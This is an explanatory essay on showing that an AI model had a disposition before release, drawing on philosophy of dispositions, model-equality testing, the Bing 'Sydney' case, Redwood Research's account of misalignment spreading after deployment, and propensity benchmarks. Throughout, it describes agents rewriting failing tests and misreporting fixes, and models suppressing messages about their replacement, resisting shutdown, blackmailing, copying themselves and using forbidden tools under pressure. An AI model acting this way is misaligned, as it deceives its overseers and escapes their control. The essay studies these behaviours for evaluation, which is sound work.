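# How to show that an AI model had a behavioural disposition before release, without interpretability tools

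## What it means for a model to have a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. A glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard. Similarly, a large language model, a program that generates text and can operate other software by generating commands, may have a tendency to flatter its users or hide its mistakes even if nothing prompts it to do so for months. When a model misbehaves, or people fear that it will, they often want to know whether it had the tendency before the developer released it. The answer affects whether testing could have caught the fault and who should be held responsible for the harm.

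Developers make these models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Each error slightly changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically good answers to requests, so that it behaves like an assistant. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The stages can overlap and repeat. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and eventually picks one to release.

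Users usually interact with a deployed system, which combines the weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator writes), tools, memory and filters. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) uses the term "scaffold" for the software that feeds the model information from files and websites and turns its text into actions. A model inside a scaffold is an agent. A developer can change the prompt or a filter without changing the weights, or release new weights under an old product name, so "the model" that did something in March may not be the same system that is on sale in June.

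### Act, disposition, propensity, capability, goal

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes one of the project's automated tests fail. The agent tries several repairs, but none of them works. It then rewrites the test to pass despite the bug and reports that the bug is gone.

A single case of an agent rewriting a test might reflect a standing tendency, an odd instruction somewhere in the agent's files, or a very rare chance outcome, since models usually choose their words partly at random. The disposition, if there is one, is the tendency to rewrite tests when honest repairs fail. Propensity is the measure of that tendency. If someone runs the same weights through 200 similar jobs and the agent rewrites the test in 14, its propensity under those conditions is about 7%.

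A disposition is different from a capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young roughly define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but have no tendency to do so. The coding agent can edit test files, since that is part of its job, but we still have to find out when it does.

Capabilities and propensities also affect success differently, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues. The usual model of a capability, which the paper takes from psychological testing, gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is difficulty, a sets how steep the curve is, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, θ is the propensity's strength, and the paper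 multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product, so that success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In the paper's example, a system that likes red has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, it takes a much stronger one. The coding agent likewise needs a moderate reluctance to touch tests, because with too little it will cheat and with too much it will refuse to correct a test that is wrong.

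Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing tests often conflate propensity with capability, and they wrote deliberately easy questions to keep the two apart. The same concern applies to an agent that never rewrites a test because it cannot find the file. It may still be disposed to rewrite tests, and may start doing so when its search tool improves.

Saying that a model has a goal is a stronger claim than saying that it has a disposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a philosophical view on which whether an AI agent has beliefs and desires depends on whether its behavioural dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The paper's example is a simulated character whose initial description included planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that aim, little unifies the many conversations it has through the day. Hellrigel-Holderbaum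 and Young use a weaker standard, and count a system as having a goal if attributing one helps to predict what it will do. By either standard, 14 rewritten tests out of 200 do not establish that the agent has the goal of deceiving its employer, but an evaluator can show that it tends to rewrite tests without establishing that goal.

### The conditional analysis, and three ways it fails

The simplest philosophical definition of a disposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis, holds that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C arose. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it. The definition is attractive for testing models because a tester can bring about C and see whether M follows. However, this test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

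C. B. Martin made the best-known case against the analysis in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). His example, which Hájek quotes in *Minkish dispositions* (2016), is a dead wire attached to a machine called an electro-fink. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts, so current flows on contact even though the untouched wire is dead. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) accepted the refutation and observed that a reverse-cycle machine could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* (2008) gives a more everyday example, in which a man is determined to douse a flammable object with water the moment a flame comes near.

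For a model, the counterpart of a fink is a later update. Suppose the developer watches for agents stuck on failing tests and installs corrected weights as soon as one appears, before the agent has changed anything. The old weights had the tendency to cheat, but the conditions that would have revealed it triggered their replacement. Most real updates come on the developer's own schedule or after the damage, so they are not strictly finks, but anyone who tests the product afterwards is still testing different weights. The forward cycle also has a counterpart. If testers fine-tune a model on examples of cheating to see how easily it starts to cheat, and it then cheats, the fine-tuning may have created the disposition.

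Lewis's repair suits a model better than it suits a glass. He proposed that an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, were the object to keep that property for long enough after the stimulus arrived. (His full version also requires that the property be the whole of the object's own contribution.) In Lewis's example, a sorcerer casts a spell on a glass, and nobody can hold its microstructure steady while he does. Holding a model's weights steady is routine, because a tester can load the saved checkpoint and supply the conditions without changing it. Lewis also held that exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, are disposed alike. A copied file of weights is about as exact as a duplicate can be, so re-running the released weights a year later can show what the released model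 was disposed to do, provided that the surrounding software and the settings match.

The repair does not obviously help with masks. *How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston, 1992) describes a fragile glass cup with packing inside it. Without the packing, a blow would break a few bonds and deform the cup, and then many more bonds would break and it would shatter. The packing stops the deformation, so the cup survives. Johnston says the cup is still fragile and the packing masks its fragility. An output filter can mask a model's disposition in much the same way. Suppose a company installs a program that rejects any change to a test file. The agent still writes the edits, but the filter drops them, so users see a product that seems honest. To find out whether the weights have the disposition, someone has to run the model with the filter off or read the log of blocked edits.

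A mimic makes something behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Johnston's chalice is solid gold and not at all fragile, but an angel has decided to shatter it when it is dropped. Lewis borrows Daniel Nolan's example of the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. A role-play instruction can have the same effect on a model. If a coding agent is told to play a lazy contractor who fakes his results, a faked result is poor evidence about its ordinary work. Such instructions can outweigh the differences between models. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models five personas each (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored all 25 combinations for how well they matched a set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. These shares depend on how much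 the chosen personas differed, but *EigenBench* takes the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

Role-play is an awkward example of mimicking because the instruction works through the model's own weights, whereas the angel has nothing to do with the gold. Under Johnston's general definition, a display is mimicked when its cause lies outside both the object and the stated circumstances. A transcript of an agent told to play a cheat is therefore weak evidence that the agent fakes results in ordinary bug-fixing, since the instruction is not part of those circumstances. The same transcript is direct evidence that the agent will cheat for anyone who asks it to play a cheat.

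### Whose disposition, and under what conditions

Not everyone thinks that these cases refute the simple analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without the packing. Hájek replies similarly about the sorcerer's glass, and recommends including the environment in the stimulus. He points out that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, but an identical match in a vacuum is not. Lewis suspected that the dispute over masks might be a difference in book-keeping, and for practical purposes that seems right. "The weights tend to rewrite tests" and "the deployed system, with its filter, does not" can both be true, and when a developer and a critic argue, each may simply be asserting one of them.

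Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither, so anyone who picks on Willie gets hurt. Lewis says the protective disposition belongs to the brother. Similarly, suppose the coding agent's scaffold contains a forgotten script that deletes any test that fails three times. Users would see tests disappear and blame the model. But the disposition belongs to the deployed system, not the weights, so retraining the model would not stop the deletions.

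A claim that a model has a disposition needs to specify the conditions for the behaviour as carefully as it specifies what has the disposition. Almost any model can be brought to produce almost any output. A user can ask it to repeat a sentence, and someone with access to the weights can train it to say whatever they like, so the fact that someone got a model to do something shows very little. Barbara Vetter, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, leaves the stimulus out of the analysis and treats dispositions as akin to what a thing *can* do. But even on her view, a breakable object is fragile only if it breaks in a sufficiently large proportion of the relevant cases. The opposite error is to leave the conditions vague. Critics of the conditional analysis point out that "it would break if struck, other things being equal" threatens to mean only that it would break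 unless it didn't. Accusing a model of cheating "in the right circumstances" is similarly empty until someone specifies the circumstances.

Chance is a further complication. Hájek asks about a glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck. The glass is fragile, yet it is false that it *would* break, because it might not. A language model's behaviour is nearly always a matter of chance too, usually with much lower odds. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account fits models better. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in some suitable proportion of fully specified C-cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many such cases and no obvious way to weight them. Propensity as a rate is a similar idea, and the same objection applies to it. The 7% in the coding example is the rate for the 200 jobs that someone chose. With harder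 bugs or a stricter deadline in the prompt, it might have been 30%.

It also matters that the model encounters the conditions themselves, not just a description of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast asking a model outright whether it would copy itself to avoid retirement with giving it what an agent inside a company might actually receive: lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, and an email about the new version that arrives tomorrow. The agent would have to infer the threat from these messages. A model's answer to the direct question is weak evidence of what it would do in that situation.

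### What counts as evidence, and who needs it

Researchers might one day settle some of these questions directly with interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural. Without interpretability tools, there are seven main sources of evidence.

| Evidence | How someone obtains it | Who can usually obtain it |
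|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Put the model in chosen conditions many times and count what it does | Anyone with access to the model |
| Replayed conversations | Restart the model from a stored point in a transcript, edited or not | Whoever holds the transcript and can run the same weights |
| Saved checkpoints | Run one test on copies from different moments in training | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them |
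| Training records | Search the data, scoring rules and logs for what training rewarded | The developer |
| Retraining experiments | Train again with a suspect ingredient added or removed, and compare | The developer; outside researchers on smaller models |
| Reconstructed incidents | Rebuild the prompt, tools and files of a real event and run it again | The developer and the operator, with their logs |
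| The model's own statements | Question the model, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts | Anyone for answers; often only the developer for the full reasoning |

The chain of thought belongs on the list because it is also model output. None of these sources shows the disposition directly, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that different dispositions can produce the same outputs under the conditions sampled. One agent may always leave tests alone, while another may do so only when a human reviewer is copied in. If every trial includes a reviewer, their records look the same. A model may also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). But if the model rewrites tests in a fair re-run of the released weights, this shows that those weights had the tendency under those conditions, however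 many later trials the model passes.

How much of this evidence people need depends on the decision they have to make. A developer about to release a model has nearly all the evidence in the table and no incident yet to explain. A modest suspicion may be reason enough to delay, since a bad release would do much more harm than further testing. An incident investigator works backwards from one act and has to rule out the filter, the forgotten script and the strange instruction before attributing the act to the weights. Regulators mostly want to know whether the developer's claims before release were true, and they depend on the developer for the records unless the law lets them demand access. A court considers the evidence last, often years later and with two sides disputing every step, and the law on defects may require it to decide what the product was like when it left the developer's control.

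## Stating the claim and fixing the date

A testable claim that a model had a disposition before release specifies the weights, the behaviour, the trigger conditions (the inputs, tools, instructions and pressures under which the behaviour appears) and the date. After an incident, someone usually says that the model was always like that. This is too vague to test, because "the model" could mean a product name, a set of weights or a whole deployed system, and "always" could mean since last month or since the first week of pretraining.

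For the coding agent, the claim might be that on 3 March, the day of release, the released weights would rewrite a failing test and report the bug as fixed in at least 5% of jobs in which three honest repairs had failed. The claim would apply to the model running in the company's standard scaffold with permission to edit test files. This is specific enough to be proved wrong. The behaviour also has to be something that two people can look for in a transcript and agree about. They would mostly agree on whether the model "changes a test and leaves the change out of its final report", but could easily disagree on whether it "acts deceptively".

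People tend to leave the conditions out of claims about a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that any claim about a deployed model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as people intend) should name the model, the scaffold and the context, which covers the users, the task and the oversight. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold and C is the context. In their example, two medical services use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The two services respond differently to a question about a drug interaction, and nobody could have predicted the difference by testing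 the weights alone.

They also ran a small experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four system prompts, for a total of 180 transcripts. One system prompt was plain, one required clarifying questions, one required a plan for the user to approve, and one, the checking prompt, told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders, who did not know which system prompt had been used, scored from 0 to 2 how far each reply helped the user to verify it. On the 12 prompts that left out necessary details, the checking prompt raised Claude's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four system prompts. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and only 0.50 with the checking prompt, but its differences were not statistically significant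 (p = 0.063).

Twelve prompts per condition is very few, and the team varied only the system prompt, not tools or memory. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and do not claim that the pattern holds for other models. Still, Claude's result is large enough to show that test conditions matter. Someone who tested it only with the plain prompt would have reported a habit that a few lines of instruction reverse. The paper's reporting template would replace "model M is aligned" with a statement that M, under scaffold S and in context C, scores X on particular measures. The template lacks a field for the date, which a claim about the past needs.

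### Three dates

"It was like that already" can refer to a time before training ended, to the moment of release or to the time of the incident. Incident logs can establish what the deployed system did that day. Showing that the model already behaved that way at release requires running the released weights or showing that the incident involved them. Showing that the tendency existed before training ended requires saved checkpoints or training records, because the final weights do not show when it developed.

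"Before training ended" covers a long period. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists several ways a model could acquire a bad tendency. It might learn during RL to write code that merely outputs the answers a test expects, and then do the same for customers. It might also keep a tendency from pretraining that later training failed to suppress, as Anthropic believes happened with blackmail by Claude models acting as agents. Both tendencies would predate release, but the developer would have rewarded the first and failed to remove the second.

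"Release" can be ambiguous too. Anthropic first deployed Mythos Preview internally, then gave it to a small set of outside customers, and as of April 2026 had not made it generally available. An employee could have encountered a fault weeks before the first customer did. Anyone making the claim should therefore specify whether "release" means first internal use, first outside use or general availability.

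### The argument from unchanged weights

If the weights at the incident are the released ones, a short argument carries the evidence back from the incident to the release.

1. From its weights and the full input, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The full input is everything the model receives at that moment, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents.
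2. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So the weights W, the full input x and the sampling settings together determine the probability of every possible reply y, which we can write as P(y | x, W).
3. The weights at the incident are the same as the weights at release, and so are the settings.
4. Therefore P(y | x, W) is the same on both dates. If the agent had a 30% chance of rewriting the test when it received that input in June, it would have had a 30% chance on the same input in March, even if nobody had yet given it any such input.

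This is close to arithmetic, and it applies Lewis's point about exact duplicates to a file. Rounding can make the same weights produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, so *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying which model a provider has run, calls generation "near-deterministic" once both sides share the random seed that controls the sampling.

This conclusion covers only one exact input, which for an agent may run to tens of thousands of words and never occur again. To show a tendency across bug-fixing jobs, someone has to vary the input and find that the behaviour persists. The argument also applies to each step of an agent's work separately, because new material arrives from outside between steps. The model's weights in March did not determine which bug a customer would have in June.

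Changes to the surrounding system limit the argument in different ways. A new system prompt, tool or memory changes the input x. A new filter changes what happens to the output y after the model has produced it. A router, which divides requests among models, may have sent the request to different weights. Step 3 is false if the provider silently updates the weights. Strictly speaking, it is also false if the provider quantizes the weights, which means storing each number less precisely, to save money.

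Changing a model's input after release weakens the claim that it already had the disposition, but less than changing its weights does. Suppose the operator gave the agent a memory in May and it cheated in June. The released weights would have responded the same way in March to the same input, including the memory. But it no longer follows that the system on sale in March, which had no memory, would have cheated anybody.

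### Rival explanations

Whoever claims that the tendency was there at release has to deal with at least four other explanations.

| Rival explanation | What would separate it from the claim |
|---|---|
| The model acquired the tendency after release | Run the archived release weights and the incident weights on the same inputs. If only the incident weights misbehave, the tendency came later. |
| The surrounding system produced the act | Keep the weights and change one part at a time: restore the old prompt, remove a script, turn a filter off. If the act stops when one part goes, that part contributed. |
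| The model copied other agents' messages | Remove those messages, or replace them with harmless ones, and run the job again. If the act persists at the same rate, copying does not explain it. |
| It was chance | Run the exact input many times and count how often the act recurs. |

All four checks depend on having kept the right records, and reconstructing an incident well enough to run them is a separate skill.

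The results may also be mixed. If removing a script halves the rate of test-rewriting, both the script and the weights contributed. If the cheating turns out to require other agents' messages, the agent may not cheat when working alone, but its weights did have a tendency to pick up cheating from other agents. If the weights have not changed since release, they had that tendency then.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of faking a result on any given job. Over a million jobs, users should expect about ten fakes, and newspapers may report one of them. That one case is no evidence that the rate is 5%. Chance could explain it even if the tendency was too weak to matter, or too rare for ordinary testing to find. But the tendency still existed on release day, because the weights already determined the 1 in 100,000 rate.

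### Misalignment that spreads after release

When many copies of a model work together, a disposition acquired after release becomes hard to tell apart from one copied from other agents. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model with largely benign motivations at the start can develop dangerous ones in use. Redwood imagines a model that only very occasionally adopts an ambitious goal of its own, perhaps when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real task. Tests before release might never include such a task. One instance of the model could then pass the goal to others through a shared codebase or the internet. A more capable one could set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and tamper with the prompts, memory files or servers that other copies use.

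Redwood thinks this is the most likely near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers, because it demands less of the model. A model that comes out of training with a hidden agenda has to conceal it through most of its testing, whereas a model that took this route would have almost nothing to conceal until after release. Redwood still considers the outcome quite unlikely for now, because current models are not reliable, stealthy or far-sighted enough.

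Redwood cites a real case, the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. Redwood interprets this as a stray character trait spreading through public posts, but does not rule out a changed system prompt or an update, so the episode is suggestive at best.

Most of these routes don't change the weights, so a model could have behaved well at release even if its weights would always have made it respond badly to a contaminated codebase. Two of Redwood's possibilities invalidate the argument from unchanged weights. Future systems might keep training while in use, which would change their weights. An intruder (human or AI) might also add steering vectors, which are numbers that alter a model's internal activations as it runs. The stored file would still match the released one, but the model running on the server would behave differently.

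Redwood Research also checked what companies had published about this risk, for models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. It found no discussion of spread in Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1, xAI's on Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's on GPT-5.5. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control of the model but didn't discuss spread. Only Anthropic addressed it, in its report on Mythos Preview, arguing mainly that the model lacks the care and strategic competence to spread a plan without someone noticing quickly. Redwood largely agrees, but criticizes Anthropic for not using that analysis in its overall risk assessment.

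Anthropic and Redwood disagree mostly about what past good behaviour can prove. Anthropic reasons that if its earlier models had been coherently pursuing dangerous goals, warning signs would have appeared after deployment, and that their absence is some evidence about the next model. It gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview is a larger step up in capability than previous releases. Redwood doubts that a similar argument would work for spread, since better planning, hacking and stealth are what would make spread possible. This doubt is reasonable because a clean record covers only the models and conditions that produced it, and an assessment at release only the start of a deployment. Redwood therefore asks Anthropic to assess how stable a model's motivations remain during use.

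### Showing that two models are the same

Anyone who holds the weight files can easily compare them using cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file of any size, and changing even one bit of the file will almost certainly change the hash. If the hash from release day matches the hash of the file on the server at the time of the incident, the two files are almost certainly the same.

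Someone must have recorded the hash at release, preferably with a copy held outside the company, because a hash computed after the incident cannot show what the developer released. Even if the hashes match, the investigator needs version and routing logs to show which file produced the response the user received that day. A mismatch is less conclusive than a match, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash. The weights themselves are the most useful thing to archive, because people can run them again as well as compare them.

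Outsiders usually have only an interface through which they send prompts and receive replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, show how much they can do with that. The user collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the interface under suspicion, and then tests whether both sets could have come from one distribution. To compare two replies, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token; call this count k. For each prompt, it then estimates

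MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are replies from the reference, q and q′ are replies from the interface, and E means the average. (MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy.) If both sources produce the same distribution of replies, a reply from one resembles a reply from the other as much as it resembles its own kind, and the expected result is zero. To find out whether a positive result is just luck, the user can shuffle the labels on the replies many times and see how often the shuffled sets give a result as large.

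In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with an average of ten replies per prompt. At a 5% false alarm rate, their test's median power (the rate at which it detects real changes) was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text). It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit copies. After a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia. It always detected the substitution of a different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75% for some pairs.

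They then tried it on 31 commercial services that nine companies were running with Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different developer's model would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect outputs.

How well a disposition can be dated depends largely on the reference available. Anyone can download a model with published weights and run it years later. For a closed model, the reference has to be old output from the same interface, so a user can test for a change since release only if they saved replies at the time, for example a few hundred on release day.

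A positive result shows that something changed, which might be the weights, their precision or a hidden system prompt. A negative result does not prove that nothing changed, because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, their measure can be zero for two distributions that differ. Also, 50-token continuations of Wikipedia will not reveal whether an agent has started to cheat when its repairs fail. An auditor who wants to detect that should include prompts that resemble the trigger conditions.

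An auditor who has the reference weights can run closer checks. *DiFR* describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares one reply per prompt from the interface with typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The test checks whether the interface's reply ranks among the local ones as a random draw would. If the provider also shares its random seed, the auditor can try to regenerate the interface's reply, which makes it much harder for the provider to substitute another model undetected.

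### The Sydney complaint

Microsoft launched a new chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days users were publishing hostile and erratic conversations with it. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. People then found a complaint that a user in India had posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The user wrote that a Bing chatbot called Sydney had become rude after being compared to a robot. Mollman (2023) writes in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that when the user talked about reporting the chatbot, it answered that nobody would listen.

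The evidence suggests that the model always behaved this way, but may not prove it. The behaviour matches well. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, thought that the thread contained all the misbehaviour that had come to light that February. The date also looks solid, although Microsoft's forum has since gone offline and only an archived copy remains. However, Mollman noted that Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic.

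The conditions partly match. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, told Willison that a long run of rude or strange messages could confuse the model about who had said what, so that it began to predict the user's next line instead of answering. The November quarrel looks like that sort of conversation, but the full input would include a system prompt, which is missing from the complaint.

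The weights are unknown, so the user in India may have been talking to the model that Microsoft launched in February, an earlier version of it, or something else called Sydney. Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old codename for a feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing in India since late 2020, and the name could therefore refer to any version from those two years. Slashdot's *Microsoft Has Been Secretly Testing Its Bing Chatbot 'Sydney' For Years* quotes The Verge, whose sources said that early versions had far less personality until late 2022, and that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with Microsoft that summer.

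According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), Parakhin at first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Even if the complaint was about a predecessor, it was reason enough for Microsoft to test the new model for the same fault. But to establish whether the released model already had the tendency in November, Microsoft would need a log of which model answered Bing users in India that day, and a copy of that model's weights.

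## Designing tests for a tendency before release

A propensity test measures how often a model misbehaves when given the opportunity. If a developer runs the test on the weights it is about to release and keeps dated transcripts, it has evidence of how those weights behaved under those conditions before release. With such a record, Microsoft could have answered most of the questions about Sydney.

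### Building a test

The tester counts how often the coding agent changes a test and leaves the change out of its final report. The scenario must make this possible without asking for it. The tester might give the agent a working project, a bug that is hard to fix properly and permission to edit the test files, and say nothing about shortcuts. If the prompt told the agent to make the tests pass by any means, the agent might rewrite a test simply because it was following instructions.

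The tester then changes one condition at a time, for example by running the same jobs with and without a deadline. If the tester adds a deadline and a new system prompt together, they can't tell which one changed the agent's behaviour. To study many conditions, the tester can instead set each one at random, independently of the others, and separate their effects statistically.

The score should depend on what the agent does, rather than on what it says it would do in a questionnaire. A program can compare the test files before and after the job, and a person or a second model can check whether the agent's final report mentions any changes.

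One run per job is rarely enough. If the agent rewrites the test in 14 of 200 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 4% to 11%. This interval accounts only for chance variation. Getting 14 in 200 runs of a single job would give the same interval but wouldn't show how the agent behaves on other jobs, so it is better to spread the runs over many different bugs.

The control scenario removes the motive by giving the agent a bug that it can fix honestly, and keeps everything else the same. If the agent rewrites tests just as often, failed repairs are not the trigger, and it may misunderstand what the tests are for. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, applies similar reasoning to models that resist being shut down. Such a model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the testers may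 have found a prompt that exploits how easily language models can be pushed into almost any behaviour. Varying the threat while keeping the rest of the scenario the same helps to distinguish these explanations.

### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested 12 models on 979 scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent a job in a simulated workplace and two tools to do it, one safe and one dangerous. The dangerous tools simulate abilities in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself, gathering resources or evading control). The agent's instructions forbid the dangerous tool by name and describe the harm it would do. They also say that both tools achieve the same result. The agent's choice should therefore not depend on its skill.

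Every call to the safe tool returns an error and an assurance that the server, not the agent, is at fault. After 12 turns, or sooner if the agent gives up, it receives a message that raises the pressure. There are 12 such messages, each more intense than the last, from senders ranging from automated notification systems to executives and board members. Each run uses one of six forms of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks in all. Each form has five components, and the table gives one from each.

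| Form of pressure | At its mildest | At its strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The deadline is over six months away | Less than an hour remains |
| Money | Revenue falls by 1–5% | Revenue falls by over 95% |
| Scarce resources | 95–99% of processing power remains | Less than 1% remains |
| Self-preservation | There are whispers of replacing the agent | Replacement is imminent |
| Power | Success brings influence over the task | Success brings influence over nearly the whole organisation |
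| Weak oversight | Risky actions are 90–99% likely to be caught | The chance of being caught is 0.01% |

Sehwag and colleagues call the last form "evaluation awareness", but it concerns how closely anyone is watching the agent, not whether the agent can tell it is in a test.

A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the dangerous tool at least once, averaged over the four fields. The team ran the full-pressure test twice, first with tool names that sounded harmful and then with names that sounded harmless. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

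| Model | No pressure, harmful name | Full pressure, harmful name | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

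Sehwag and colleagues compare rates of 2.2% for o3 and 7.8% for o4-mini with a rise to as much as 59.3%. The 59.3% is o4-mini's rate after two changes: adding pressure and giving the dangerous tool a harmless name. Pressure raised the rate from 7.8% to 15.8%, and the harmless name added the other 43.5 points. The name therefore mattered far more than the pressure for o4-mini, but it made almost no difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the team asked the models whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tool, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average.

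The rise under pressure is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because the pressured runs also give a model more chances to misbehave. The no-pressure score covers one round of up to 12 turns. The full-pressure score covers 13 rounds and up to 156 turns, and a single use of the dangerous tool at any point counts. If GPT-4o had an independent 4.7% chance of using the tool in every round and the pressure messages had no effect, it would use the tool in 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³, or about 46.5%, of the scenarios. Its actual score was 46.1%. The same calculation gives about 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 77.8%, so repetition alone is a poor explanation for that model's score.

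This calculation is rough because rounds of one conversation are not independent. Some evidence also suggests that the messages did affect GPT-4o, since over 90% of its uses of the dangerous tool came immediately after one. A control group that received 12 neutral reminders would have largely settled the question.

The broken safe tool also limits what the test can show. An agent can finish the job only by using the dangerous tool, and if it declines, it gets the next message. The scores therefore measure what a model does when the safe tool has failed and its superiors keep pressuring it. That can happen in a real company, but the 59.3% is not o4-mini's general rate of dangerous behaviour.

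### Which conditions change behaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. They were more interested in what changes the rate of such behaviour than in the rate itself. In one environment, a manager asks an email assistant to send a message opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the assistant may fail to send it. In another, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The team registered its research questions and analysis before collecting 628,653 samples from 23 models.

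Twelve features of the environments varied independently. Six were "strategic", meaning roughly that they ought to matter to a model pursuing a goal:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted
- whether the model faced a threat such as replacement
- whether anyone would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would actually work
- whether its reasoning was private

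The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label that marked off the model's reasoning.

To separate the effects, the team fitted a logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂).

P is the probability of the unsanctioned act, b is a baseline, and each c is the amount that one feature F adds or subtracts. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as a rise from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. In percentage points, the second rise is 17 times as large.

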